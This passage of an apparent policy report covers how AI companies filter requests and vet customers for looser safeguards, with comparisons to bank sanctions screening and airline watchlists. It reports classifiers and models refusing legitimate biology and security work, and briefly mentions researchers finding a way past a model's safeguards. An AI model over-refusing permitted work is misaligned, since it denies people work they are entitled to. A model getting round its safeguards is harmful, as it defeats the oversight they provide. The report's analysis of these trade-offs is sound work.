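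A better measure comes from comparing two versions of the same model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are identical apart from their safeguards, which are looser on Mythos. Anthropic tested both on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer, and Fable scored 5.1 points lower. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic attributed the loss to cybersecurity safeguards on tasks unrelated to security. If a weaker model took over the blocked tasks and solved some of them, the classifiers stopped more tasks than the 5.1-point gap suggests. But the loss in everyday use is probably smaller, because benchmark tasks are harder and more technical than most people's requests.

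For biologists, the clearest evidence is Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026 it rewrote the written categories and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent in its own tests. Most of the earlier blocks had therefore been of requests that Anthropic was willing to answer once it could identify them. The change mainly helped students, healthcare professionals, and people asking about symptoms or lab results. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

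Security work has also become easier. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the text programmers write. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, because Anthropic thinks that work more often helps attackers, who usually don't have the source code. On a sample of purely defensive work, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5 but more than Claude Opus 5. A language model classified the sessions as defensive, so the result depends partly on its accuracy. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests of Fable 5.2, released in November, showed 55 percent fewer blocked requests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before.

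Refusals can fall because a classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or because the company has made it more lenient. To tell which, one also needs to know how often the classifier misses harmful requests. Anthropic's September system card reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on a test set of harmful cybersecurity requests. That is reassuring about obvious cases, but the test cannot show further improvement and might not detect a small decline.

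The model's own training can also make it refuse harmless requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. The company has moved much of the protection for Mythos 5.1 into separate classifiers, and the model itself rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

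Anthropic defends its wide margin by saying that the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. This is a fairly strong argument for a temporary measure, especially as blocked users could use another capable model, but it weakens the longer the restrictions last. Security and biomedical researchers lose the most, and some of their work protects against the same attacks and diseases that the safeguards are meant to prevent. Nobody has measured how much of that work the restrictions have delayed.

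### When the answer depends on who is asking

A date of birth can settle whether an alert about a name has found the right person, but often no similar detail can settle whether a request to an AI model is harmful. Anthropic gives two examples to explain why it cannot easily separate medical research from weapons work. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In cybersecurity, Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful high-risk work lies in who is doing it and "under what authorization".

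A better classifier cannot fully solve this problem. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker send the same text, any classifier that reads only the text must give them the same score. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who ask a particular question have a good reason. No threshold will separate the other five from them, so the company can only refuse all 100 or help all 100. The right choice depends on how much harm one of the five could cause. Refusing 95 honest people would be absurd for a question about picking locks, but might be justified for one about making a virus more dangerous.

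The rest of the conversation can help a model judge an ambiguous request. A question about a toxin is more worrying after the user has described a grudge than after an hour of discussing a patient's treatment. Anthropic tests its models on ambiguous cases and long conversations for this reason, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at handling serious risks that emerge from a request's context rather than its explicit wording. But the user also writes the context, and anyone can claim to be a doctor or to have a client's permission. The model usually has no way to check. Anthropic's September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

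DNA suppliers are similarly unsure what an order is for, but they know who the customer is and can hold the order while an expert asks questions. An AI system has to decide in seconds whether to answer a request, often from someone who has supplied little more than an email address.

AI companies have therefore begun to set the strictness of their filters according to the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered with strong safeguards to the public and with looser ones to organisations that apply and pass a check. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also restricts some of Astra's security capabilities in the broadly released version and gives vetted defenders wider access.

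## Checking who the customer is before giving access to a model

An AI company that loosens its filters for some users has to decide which users to trust. The know-your-customer check it borrows from banks consists of four checks, each with a different purpose, and a customer who passes three of them can still be dangerous.

### Four checks under one name

| Check | Question | What a bank uses | What it can miss |
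|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this person who they claim to be? | A passport or other official document | A dangerous person using their own name |
| List | Is this person or company on a denylist? | Names and identifiers, compared with sanctions lists | Anyone not listed, or listed under another spelling |
| Ownership | Who owns or controls this company? | Company registers and the customer's own declaration | Connections other than ownership |
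| Purpose | Is the stated use legitimate, and does it fit this customer? | Questions, supporting documents and later payments | A plausible false story |

The Bank of Scotland case shows the difference between verifying a customer's identity and searching a sanctions list. The bank had the customer's passport but failed to match the name on it to the list, so a stricter document check would not have helped. Even a perfect list search, though, would miss a listed customer who gave someone else's name.

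An ownership check would have helped Apple, because the Slovenian company's majority owner was also on the SDN List. The check might not have caught the second company, which had taken over some of the apps.

A customer's purpose is the hardest thing to check because the customer supplies most of the evidence. Even a long relationship may not reveal it, as the Geneva lawyer's brokers found. A bank can at least compare what customers say with what they do later. For example, if a furniture shop starts receiving large payments from shipping companies in six countries, the bank can ask why.

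AI companies have begun to use parts of all four checks, mostly for customers who want more capable models or looser filters.

### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking for identity documents from organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a model. IT Brew (2025) reported that someone at the organisation had to show a government ID from a supported country, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said "a small minority of developers" were deliberately breaking its rules. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the check a "baby step" and warned of a false sense of security.

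Litan's warning is fair if a company treats a genuine passport as evidence of good intentions. But if one ID can verify only one organisation, the check still makes it harder for a developer whom OpenAI has banned to come back under a new name.

OpenAI has since split the process into a business check and an identity check, according to its *API Organization Verification*. The business check compares an organisation's legal name, address and registration details with official records, and may include "compliance or risk screening". The identity check requires a physical, unexpired government photo ID and sometimes a selfie. Some products need both checks, while advertisers need only the business check. A person can now verify only one account or organisation, which is a stricter limit on reusing an ID than before.

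Anthropic started checking identity documents in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reports that the company said the checks applied to "a small number of cases" in which it saw signs of fraud or abuse. A contractor, Persona, compares a selfie with the photo on the ID and tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. Anthropic therefore checked existing users it had become suspicious of, whereas OpenAI checked users who requested a stronger model.

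The two approaches have since moved closer together. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* now also covers businesses, which must supply a legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic also requires verification from everyone who applies for looser cybersecurity filters. A June 2026 version of *Identity verification on Claude* listed reasons Anthropic might ban someone even after verification, including being under 18 or having created the account in an unsupported location.

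### Anthropic's rule on regions and owners

Anthropic does not allow people in some countries, including China, to use its models. Companies from those countries kept getting access, for example through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the ban to organisations controlled from those countries, wherever they operate, including any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

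The company mainly argues that governments such as China's can legally compel firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary cannot easily resist. It also worries that these firms could use its models to improve their own.

The rule relies on ownership instead of judging a customer's purpose, which is harder to establish. But it also excludes a Chinese-owned design studio in Berlin that only wants help with its invoices. Because the rule specifies places instead of listing its targets like a sanctions list, Anthropic has to do a good deal of investigating to work out which companies it covers. The business details on Anthropic's verification page do not include a list of owners. Anthropic can use a registration number to look a company up, but public registers differ in how much they reveal, and indirect ownership can run through several countries.

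### Trusted access for security work

The cybersecurity programmes go furthest in judging what a customer wants a model for. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the first of them on 5 February, along with a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. A request to find flaws in code can come from a defender or an attacker, so OpenAI proposed to rely partly on who the user was.

OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Its counterpart is described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

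| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Advanced security assessments with the owner's permission |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Much the same as Daybreak Blue |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing and writing exploits, with permission |
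| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids, with permission |

For the lowest tier, Anthropic verifies the applicant's identity, asks for a description of the work and aims to decide within two days. For Red Team Access, it wants proof that the applicant already does red teaming. An established testing firm can point to an accreditation or to recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates and provide a report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It reviews applications for the top tier with the US government.

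Evidence like this is much harder to invent than a statement of purpose. But it concerns the applicant's past work and can't show what an employee will ask the model to do next month, so both companies keep some controls after approval. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can check for misuse. It also bans some activities in every tier, such as extortion and destroying data on a large scale.

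OpenAI leaves the looser setting off until an approved user turns it on, and restricts the newest models more tightly. Daybreak Blue members, for example, still have the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. In deciding applications, OpenAI also considers whether the applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A harmless applicant could therefore lose out to a more useful one, which would make no sense in a bank's sanctions check.

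A firm's approval does not cover its customers, which avoids a problem that resellers cause for DNA suppliers. OpenAI limits approved firms to using Daybreak for internal work and has a separate programme for partners. Anthropic reviews services for outside clients case by case. It approves those in which the firm's staff use the model and give clients only the finished work, but does not yet approve products that let clients prompt the model themselves.

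Approving the right person also does little good if somebody else takes over the account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that OpenAI had therefore decided to require individual members to log in with a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September 2026. OpenAI later gave existing members until 1 October. The passkey is a secret stored on a small physical device, which makes it hard to copy or to steal with a fake login page. It protects against account theft but not against misuse by the approved owner.

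### How the errors of an allowlist differ

Trusted-access programmes are allowlists, so their errors fall on different people from those of a denylist. Suppose 10,000 people want a model with looser filters and ten of them intend to misuse it. A denylist that names four of the ten lets in the other six, along with nearly all of the 9,990 honest people. Now suppose the company approves only people who can document their work, and that 70 percent of the honest applicants and one of the ten attackers can do so. The company lets in one attacker instead of six, but it turns away 2,997 honest people. (These numbers are invented. Neither company's guidance gives its approval rates.)

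Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does. A refused applicant can still use the ordinary version of the model, so they lose much less than someone whose bank freezes their money. A wrongly approved attacker gets capabilities that the filters block for everyone else. Both points favour an allowlist for the most dangerous functions, but they are weaker for routine defensive work, where honest applicants lose more if refused and attackers gain less if approved.

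The honest applicants an allowlist turns away are mostly those with little paperwork, such as a new testing firm or a skilled researcher who works alone. Neither company lets individuals apply for its red-team tier, however good their record.

People on an allowlist can also lose access after they have been approved. In August 2026, users wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, that their access had disappeared without warning. One had been a member for more than a month, reapplied on the advice of OpenAI's support staff and was told that the account was ineligible. OpenAI has since apologised for a fault in its verification process and said that it removed access from the affected accounts. It did not make clear whether the fault had shut out people who qualified or had earlier let in people who did not.

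The lists have become longer and less exclusive. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, only a few partners could use it. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) still described its successor as limited to vetted partners. Under the October rules, a lone researcher with a paid account can apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos models. More defenders benefit, but each one necessarily gets a quicker check.

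### The June 2026 order on Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order required Anthropic to distinguish foreign persons from other users, which its checks could not do. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. The requirement applied even to foreign employees at Anthropic's American offices. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* described the order as a suspension of all access by foreign nationals, which was its immediate effect.

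The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched off both models for everyone. Even if the company had already checked every user's ID, it could not have told in every case whether the order applied. It accepts driving licences, which usually do not establish citizenship. A foreign passport would not have been conclusive either, because American export rules do not normally count permanent residents as foreign persons.

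The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only routine defensive work. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not accepted that it overreacted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

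The letter cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown considers this use of both powers new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The letter also applied worldwide, although the military intelligence rule concerns particular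 countries. The firm does accept that the models' reported ability to help attackers gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, so the government was in effect running its own allowlist for a few days. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

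*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also produces more false matches in ordinary programming.

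Mayer Brown mentions one challenge to the order, which ended before any court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Kessler told Congress that letters of this kind do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He also said that AI companies now know what tools his department has. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

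Other companies have also come under pressure. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were.

### Privacy and people who cannot pass

Document checks require users to hand over a passport and an image of their face, and many object to who receives them. The chat platform Discord abandoned a plan to use Persona for age checks after users complained that one of Persona's investors is a fund run by Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the surveillance software company Palantir. Researchers then found some of Persona's code exposed on servers authorised for US government use. Persona fixed the problem and said it did not work with federal agencies, including the immigration authorities. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread about OpenAI's 2025 checks, a developer worried that a verification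 contractor could go bankrupt or be hacked and the biometric data end up with someone else.

The developer's worry is harder to answer. Any store of passports and faces attracts thieves, although an investor's other holdings are not evidence that anyone has misused the data. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images and encrypts them, that it does not train models on them, and that contracts limit what its partners may do with them. Prompt deletion would help more, because a contract can restrain an honest contractor but cannot undo a theft. The June version of Anthropic's page said Persona had to delete the data within limits that Anthropic set. The later version omits this and refers readers to the privacy policy for details.

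Other people cannot pass because they lack the right document. Both companies reject digital driving licences, temporary paper IDs and photocopies. OpenAI accepts documents only from countries it supports, but it does accept residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which helps some migrants. Neither company's verification page shows how many people fail because of their documents.

The hardware requirement adds to the problem. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes that the devices cost money, can be awkward for people with limited dexterity or vision, and may be unavailable in some countries. It suggests passkeys stored in software on a single device as a more convenient alternative. OpenAI says members without the hardware keep ordinary access. That is reasonable for occasional users but inadequate for professionals in countries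 where the devices are not sold, who may have no other way to qualify.

RUSI, a British defence think tank, raises a broader objection in its commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. It accepts that there are good reasons for tiers but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what someone refused access can do about it. Anthropic's October guidance partly answers this by describing in some detail what evidence applicants should provide, but each company still sets its own criteria, and these differ. RUSI also warns that allied countries have now seen how quickly Washington can cut them off from an American model, which gives them a reason to rely on models Washington cannot switch off.

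### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can run a copy. They cannot check who uses those copies or later withdraw access. In the Fable 5 dispute, for example, one of the models that reproduced the disputed results in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Checking Fable 5's customers would therefore have done very little to stop people from getting help with tasks like those.

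Customer checks can still be useful where closed models are ahead of open ones. RUSI reports that some open models are approaching the best systems on cybersecurity tests, but that closed models still had an advantage in the most advanced work on exploiting flaws in mid-2026. OpenAI expected open competitors from the start and gave this as a reason to get its own models to defenders first. Checks can give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. This benefit lasts only while closed models keep their lead, and it depends on defenders using the time.

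Another option is to check who rents the computers, since the largest models need more computing power than most people own. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and ensure that foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with capabilities useful for cyberattacks.

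The proposal drew on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, and President Biden signed the second, on AI, in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the reports on AI training but left the older order on customer identity in place. By mid-2025 the department had not issued a final rule, so the proposal had imposed no duties on cloud providers.

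## False matches and the review of alerts

All these checks search many harmless inputs for a few harmful ones. When the harmful ones are rare enough, even very accurate software raises mostly false alerts, and somebody has to clear them.

### Why most alerts are false

Precision, the share of alerts that are true matches, depends on the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false-alert rate *f*. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that trigger an alert, and the false-alert rate is the share of harmless inputs that trigger one.

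precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a company screens 10 million inputs, of which 10 are harmful. Its software detects 99 percent of the harmful inputs and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. On average, it detects 9.9 of the 10 harmful inputs and flags about 10,000 harmless ones. About 999 of every 1,000 alerts are therefore false, even though the software classifies 99.9 percent of all inputs correctly.

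Now suppose the company adds a second check, which clears 99 percent of the false alerts and keeps 95 percent of the true ones. (All these figures are invented.)

| | After the first check | After the second check |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| False alerts | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Precision | 0.1 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Harmful inputs missed, out of ten | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The second check makes precision 87 times better but misses, on average, about 0.5 more harmful inputs. Whether a precision of 8.6 percent is good enough depends on what the company does with the alerts. Having an expert read 109 files to find nine dangerous ones is well worth the effort, but refusing all 109 customers would be hard to defend unless the danger was very great.

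Even if the first check caught all ten harmful inputs, its precision would still be 0.1 percent. Halving the false-alert rate would double the precision, but for half of the alerts to be true, the software could wrongly flag only about one harmless input in a million. So screeners add a second check instead of endlessly tuning the first. The second check has to use new information, such as a date of birth, which can settle whether a match is real. Comparing the same two names again will tend to repeat the first check's mistakes.

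In *Entries Tagged "false positives"*, the security writer Bruce Schneier used the same arithmetic to argue against searching everyone's data for terrorist plots. He imagined a system that wrongly flags one in 100 harmless events and misses one in 1,000 real signs of a plot. If it searched a trillion emails, calls and purchases for ten that mattered, it would raise about 10 billion false alarms. He contrasted this with credit card fraud, which affected about 1 percent of American cards a year. If the same system screened cards, about half of its alerts would be correct.

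### Misidentified travellers

Airline screening has an even lower base rate than the invented company. In *Remarks by Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff* (2008), Chertoff said that fewer than 2,500 people were on the No Fly List and fewer than 16,000 were on the Selectee List, whose members may fly after extra screening. Kip Hawley, who ran the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), said that selectees turned up every day and people on the No Fly List at least once a month. US domestic flights carried 658 million passengers in the year to January 2006, or about 55 million a month. If one passenger a month was on the No Fly List, the base rate was about one in 55 million.

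The 658 million figure is from GAO's *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006), which also examined how often screeners had the wrong person. Between December 2003 and January 2006, agencies referred tens of thousands of possible matches to the Terrorist Screening Center, and about half were misidentifications. (The 43.4 percent that the Justice Department's inspector general reported for the period to May 2007 covers many of the same referrals.)

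A precision of about one half is far higher than the arithmetic implies, because the center received only the hardest cases. Airlines and border officers had already cleared the obvious mismatches by comparing birth dates or other details, and they generally had no readily available statistics on how many they cleared.

There were apparently a great many false matches. The New York Times' *We’ll Have to Check, Sir* (2008) quotes Chertoff as saying that one major airline had 9,000 false hits every day, which is more than three million a year. All US domestic flights together carried about 1.8 million passengers a day, so the airline would have been flagging 0.5 percent of its passengers even if it had carried every one of them.

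GAO concluded that misidentified people were probably a small fraction of everyone screened. Most alerts could still have been false, because GAO was comparing misidentified people with all passengers rather than only with those the software flagged.

The people it did flag were usually delayed. They could not check in online or at a kiosk, and some missed their flights. At the border, a possible match could lead to several hours of questioning. Two international flights to the United States, in December 2004 and May 2005, were diverted because of a possible No Fly match, and both times the passenger turned out to be the wrong person. Airport staff also stopped young children and Senator Edward Kennedy because they shared names with people on the list, according to American City & County's *Thousands wrongly on terror watch list*.

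### The "95 percent" figure in banking

People who write about bank screening often say that 95 percent of alerts are false. The figure has no clear origin. Official statistics are hard to find, and most of the numbers people cite come from companies that sell software to reduce false alerts.

The best-attributed figures come from consultancies. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring* cites McKinsey for the finding that more than 90 percent of alerts at most banks are false, and Everest Group for a 2025 benchmark of 85 to 90 percent. Both figures are for transaction monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns in payments, so they do not measure how often sanctions software picks out the wrong name. ThetaRay's *Large Tier 1 Bank reduces false positives and uncovers new AML patterns*, a vendor's case study of one bank in the Asia-Pacific region, also covers transaction monitoring.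 The bank had more than 75,000 alerts a year, and over 95 percent were false.

Sayari's *Alert Adjudication AMLA Intelligence Brief* (2026) discusses name matching and puts the share of false alerts at 90 to 95 percent, but its figures are inconsistent. It also gives a "signal-to-noise ratio" of 0.75 percent, whereas 5 to 10 genuine alerts in every 100 would make the ratio of genuine to false alerts between 5 and 11 percent. Sayari promises to reduce false alerts to "~25%", which means about 2,500 of the original 10,000 alerts. If all 500 to 1,000 genuine alerts remained, between 71 and 83 percent of the alerts left for analysts to read would be false.

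In sanctions screening, the real share of false alerts could well be higher than 95 percent. If one payment in 100,000 involved a listed person, a bank would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent payment in 5,000 to keep that share down to 95 percent. The invented bank at the start of this report flagged one in 500, and 99.5 percent of its alerts were false.

That invented bank stopped only 0.2 percent of payments, even though a high share of its alerts were false. The burden falls on the people who read the alerts and on the few customers whose names keep causing them.

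### How Secure Flight reduced false matches

Until 2009, airlines checked domestic passengers against the No Fly and Selectee Lists. In 2008, GAO interviewed 14 of them and found that they handled similar names inconsistently. Before TSA began revising its instructions that April, it had not told airlines which name variations to look for, so a passenger could match at one airline and not at another. Airlines also differed in how promptly they updated their lists, and not all of them recorded it when TSA cleared someone.

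In 2004 Congress had ordered the government to take over the matching. TSA's *Secure Flight Program* (2008), the regulation that carried out that order, also required every passenger to provide a full name, date of birth and sex. An earlier draft had made date of birth and sex optional. TSA said that sex helps because many names are used by both men and women, and a name translated from another alphabet often does not show the person's sex. A date of birth helps only if the list has one too, and DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation and Coordination of TSA’s Secure Flight Program* (2012) confirms that an entry on either list needs a first name, a last name and a full date of birth.

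The regulation set up the following process:

1. The airline sends the passenger's details to TSA about 72 hours before departure, or immediately if the passenger books later.
2. Software compares them with the two lists, and with the Cleared List of previously misidentified travellers.
3. If nothing is similar, the airline can issue a boarding pass. If something is, the software blocks the pass and a TSA analyst looks at the case, using other government databases if necessary.
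4. The analyst either releases the pass or asks the Terrorist Screening Center to confirm the match.
5. If they still cannot tell, the passenger has to show identification at the airport. The airline may also have to describe the passenger to TSA by telephone.

TSA finished moving airlines to the new system, Secure Flight, in November 2010. According to GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014), the software matched between 0.07 and 0.12 percent of domestic passengers in fiscal years 2012 and 2013. After the reviews and identity checks, between 0.0015 and 0.0026 percent of passengers were still falsely matched. Grover (2014) told Congress in *Secure Flight* that the system screened about 2 million passengers a day. If the domestic rate applied to all of them, the software made 1,400 to 2,400 initial matches a day, and 30 to 52 passengers were still wrongly matched when they reached the airport.

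The 9,000 daily hits at one airline were also initial matches, so they should be compared with the 1,400 to 2,400 across all airlines. This is still a very large improvement, and it seems to have lasted. GAO found 21 cases of mistaken identity in the redress figures for 2021 to 2023, about one in every thousand of the roughly 20,000 inquiries from US citizens, nationals and permanent residents.

The effect on missed matches is unknown. TSA did not regularly measure how many listed passengers the system missed, and it lacked timely and reliable information even on the cases it knew about. It had run tests with simulated lists and, when considering software changes, had rematched old passenger data to see whether the new version would miss anyone. GAO considered these tests helpful but no substitute for regular measurement. An incorrect birth date in a watchlist record could also make the software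 rule out a listed passenger. The published false match rate was incomplete too, because it left out people whom the system had wrongly matched to entries on its newer lists.

### What Secure Flight cost in privacy

Every passenger now gives the government a date of birth so that the government doesn't mistake a small minority of them for someone else. Some commenters on the draft regulation proposed that airlines ask for the extra details only when a name matched. TSA rejected this because the airline would have to send the data twice and the passenger might have to go to the ticket counter.

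Chertoff argued that people give more information to get a store discount card, and that "giving up a little bit more information protects privacy". EHS Today's *ACLU* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union disagreed, saying the plan infringed on privacy. Chertoff was probably right about travellers whom airlines had repeatedly mistaken for terrorists, because a birth date reveals less than hours of questioning. But store cards are optional, and most passengers had never been mistaken for terrorists.

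TSA must delete within seven days the records of passengers who do not match, but it can keep potential matches for seven years and confirmed matches for 99. It may therefore keep the records of people who merely resemble someone on a list much longer than those of other travellers.

The larger drawback was that TSA went on to use Secure Flight for more than checking passengers against watchlists. In 2008 Chertoff had said that the system "doesn't operate by giving you a numerical score". GAO reported that by 2014 TSA was using it to score passengers on their travel data and pick out low-risk travellers for faster screening. After the attempted bombing of December 2009, TSA had also begun flagging people who were on no watchlist but met certain risk criteria.

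TSA also began to match passengers against more of the terrorist watchlist in 2011. According to GAO, the Department of Homeland Security had advised against this in 2007, warning that airlines would misidentify passengers in "unjustifiable proportions without a measurable increase in security". Better matching removed much of that objection. A more accurate system can therefore lead to more screening, and the longer lists offset some of the reduction in false matches.

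Privacy oversight did not keep up with these changes. GAO (2014) found that Secure Flight staff received no job-specific refresher training on privacy, and that TSA had no comprehensive way to track privacy issues and decisions as the programme developed.

### TransUnion v. Ramirez

While TSA was adding birth dates, the American credit bureau TransUnion was selling sanctions alerts based on names alone. It began offering the product, called Name Screen, shortly after the attacks of September 2001, according to Nixon Peabody's *Son of Spokeo Article III standing in class actions* (2021). When a business ordered a credit report, software compared the consumer's first and last names with OFAC's list. If both matched, TransUnion added an alert calling the person a "potential match". According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, TransUnion compared no other data,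 and the product "generated many false positives".

One of these was Sergio Ramirez, whom a car salesman refused to sell to after seeing the alert. Ramirez sued, arguing that TransUnion had not followed reasonable procedures to make sure its files were accurate. The case became a class action for 8,185 people with OFAC alerts in their files, according to the legal publisher JD Supra, and they won about $40 million, or roughly $4,900 each.

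TransUnion had sent businesses reports containing the alerts for only 1,853 of these people, and no business had seen the alerts for the other 6,332. In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed the award by five votes to four. Troutman Pepper's *Supreme Court Decision* (2021) summarises the Court's reasoning that a concrete injury requires more than a risk of harm that never materialises. The 6,332 therefore had no standing to sue for damages in federal court, while the 1,853 did. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Reverses Class Action Award Against TransUnion* (2021) adds that a breach of a statute's procedural rules is not enough by itself to give someone standing.

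The ruling decided who could sue and did not approve of matching by name alone. But it weakens the incentive to correct false matches early, because a company can keep any number of them on file and owe federal damages only for those it passes on. The court's distinction makes sense for an alert that nobody ever reads, but it is less reassuring to the person flagged, who cannot know when a lender or car dealer will next ask for the file.

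Ramirez's case also shows that when nobody reviews an alert, the alert in effect becomes the decision. TransUnion accurately called each match only "potential", but it left the checking to businesses that had little reason to do it. A car dealer loses one sale by turning away an innocent customer, but risks a penalty by selling to someone on the SDN List. Banks make a similar calculation when they drop whole groups of customers.

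### How people review alerts

Screening systems review alerts in stages. When GAO studied the watchlist in 2006, staff at the airline or agency looked at possible matches ranked by probability and dismissed the obvious mismatches. They sent exact matches and doubtful ones to their agency's intelligence centre. If its analysts could not settle a doubtful case, they asked the Terrorist Screening Center, which could consult classified records. Banks also review alerts in stages, with junior staff clearing the easy ones.

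Reviewers work faster when they can easily get the information they need. In 2004 a New York patrol officer needed an average of 12 to 15 minutes to contact the center and resolve a possible match. By July 2006 the national average was about five minutes, according to the center's director, but this counted only the time after the center received the call. Sanction Scanner's article gives 30 to 45 minutes for a first-level review in a bank. At that rate, a bank with 1,000 alerts a day would need between 60 and 95 people working eight-hour days to complete these reviews.

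Agencies can avoid repeating some of this work by recording the result. In February 2006, US Customs and Border Protection began marking cleared travellers in its database so that officers would not keep stopping them unless new information gave a reason to. Secure Flight uses the Cleared List in the same way. In 2012 and 2013, it automatically cleared more than 99.5 percent of the people on that list who gave their redress number when they booked.

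The harder problem is keeping reviewers attentive. At the 0.1 percent precision of the invented company's first check, a reviewer who spent 30 to 45 minutes on each alert would work for three to four months, on average, before seeing a true match. A reviewer who cleared every alert without reading it would be right 999 times out of 1,000. The company could not tell careful reviewers from those who clear alerts out of habit by counting how many alerts they close or how often they are right.

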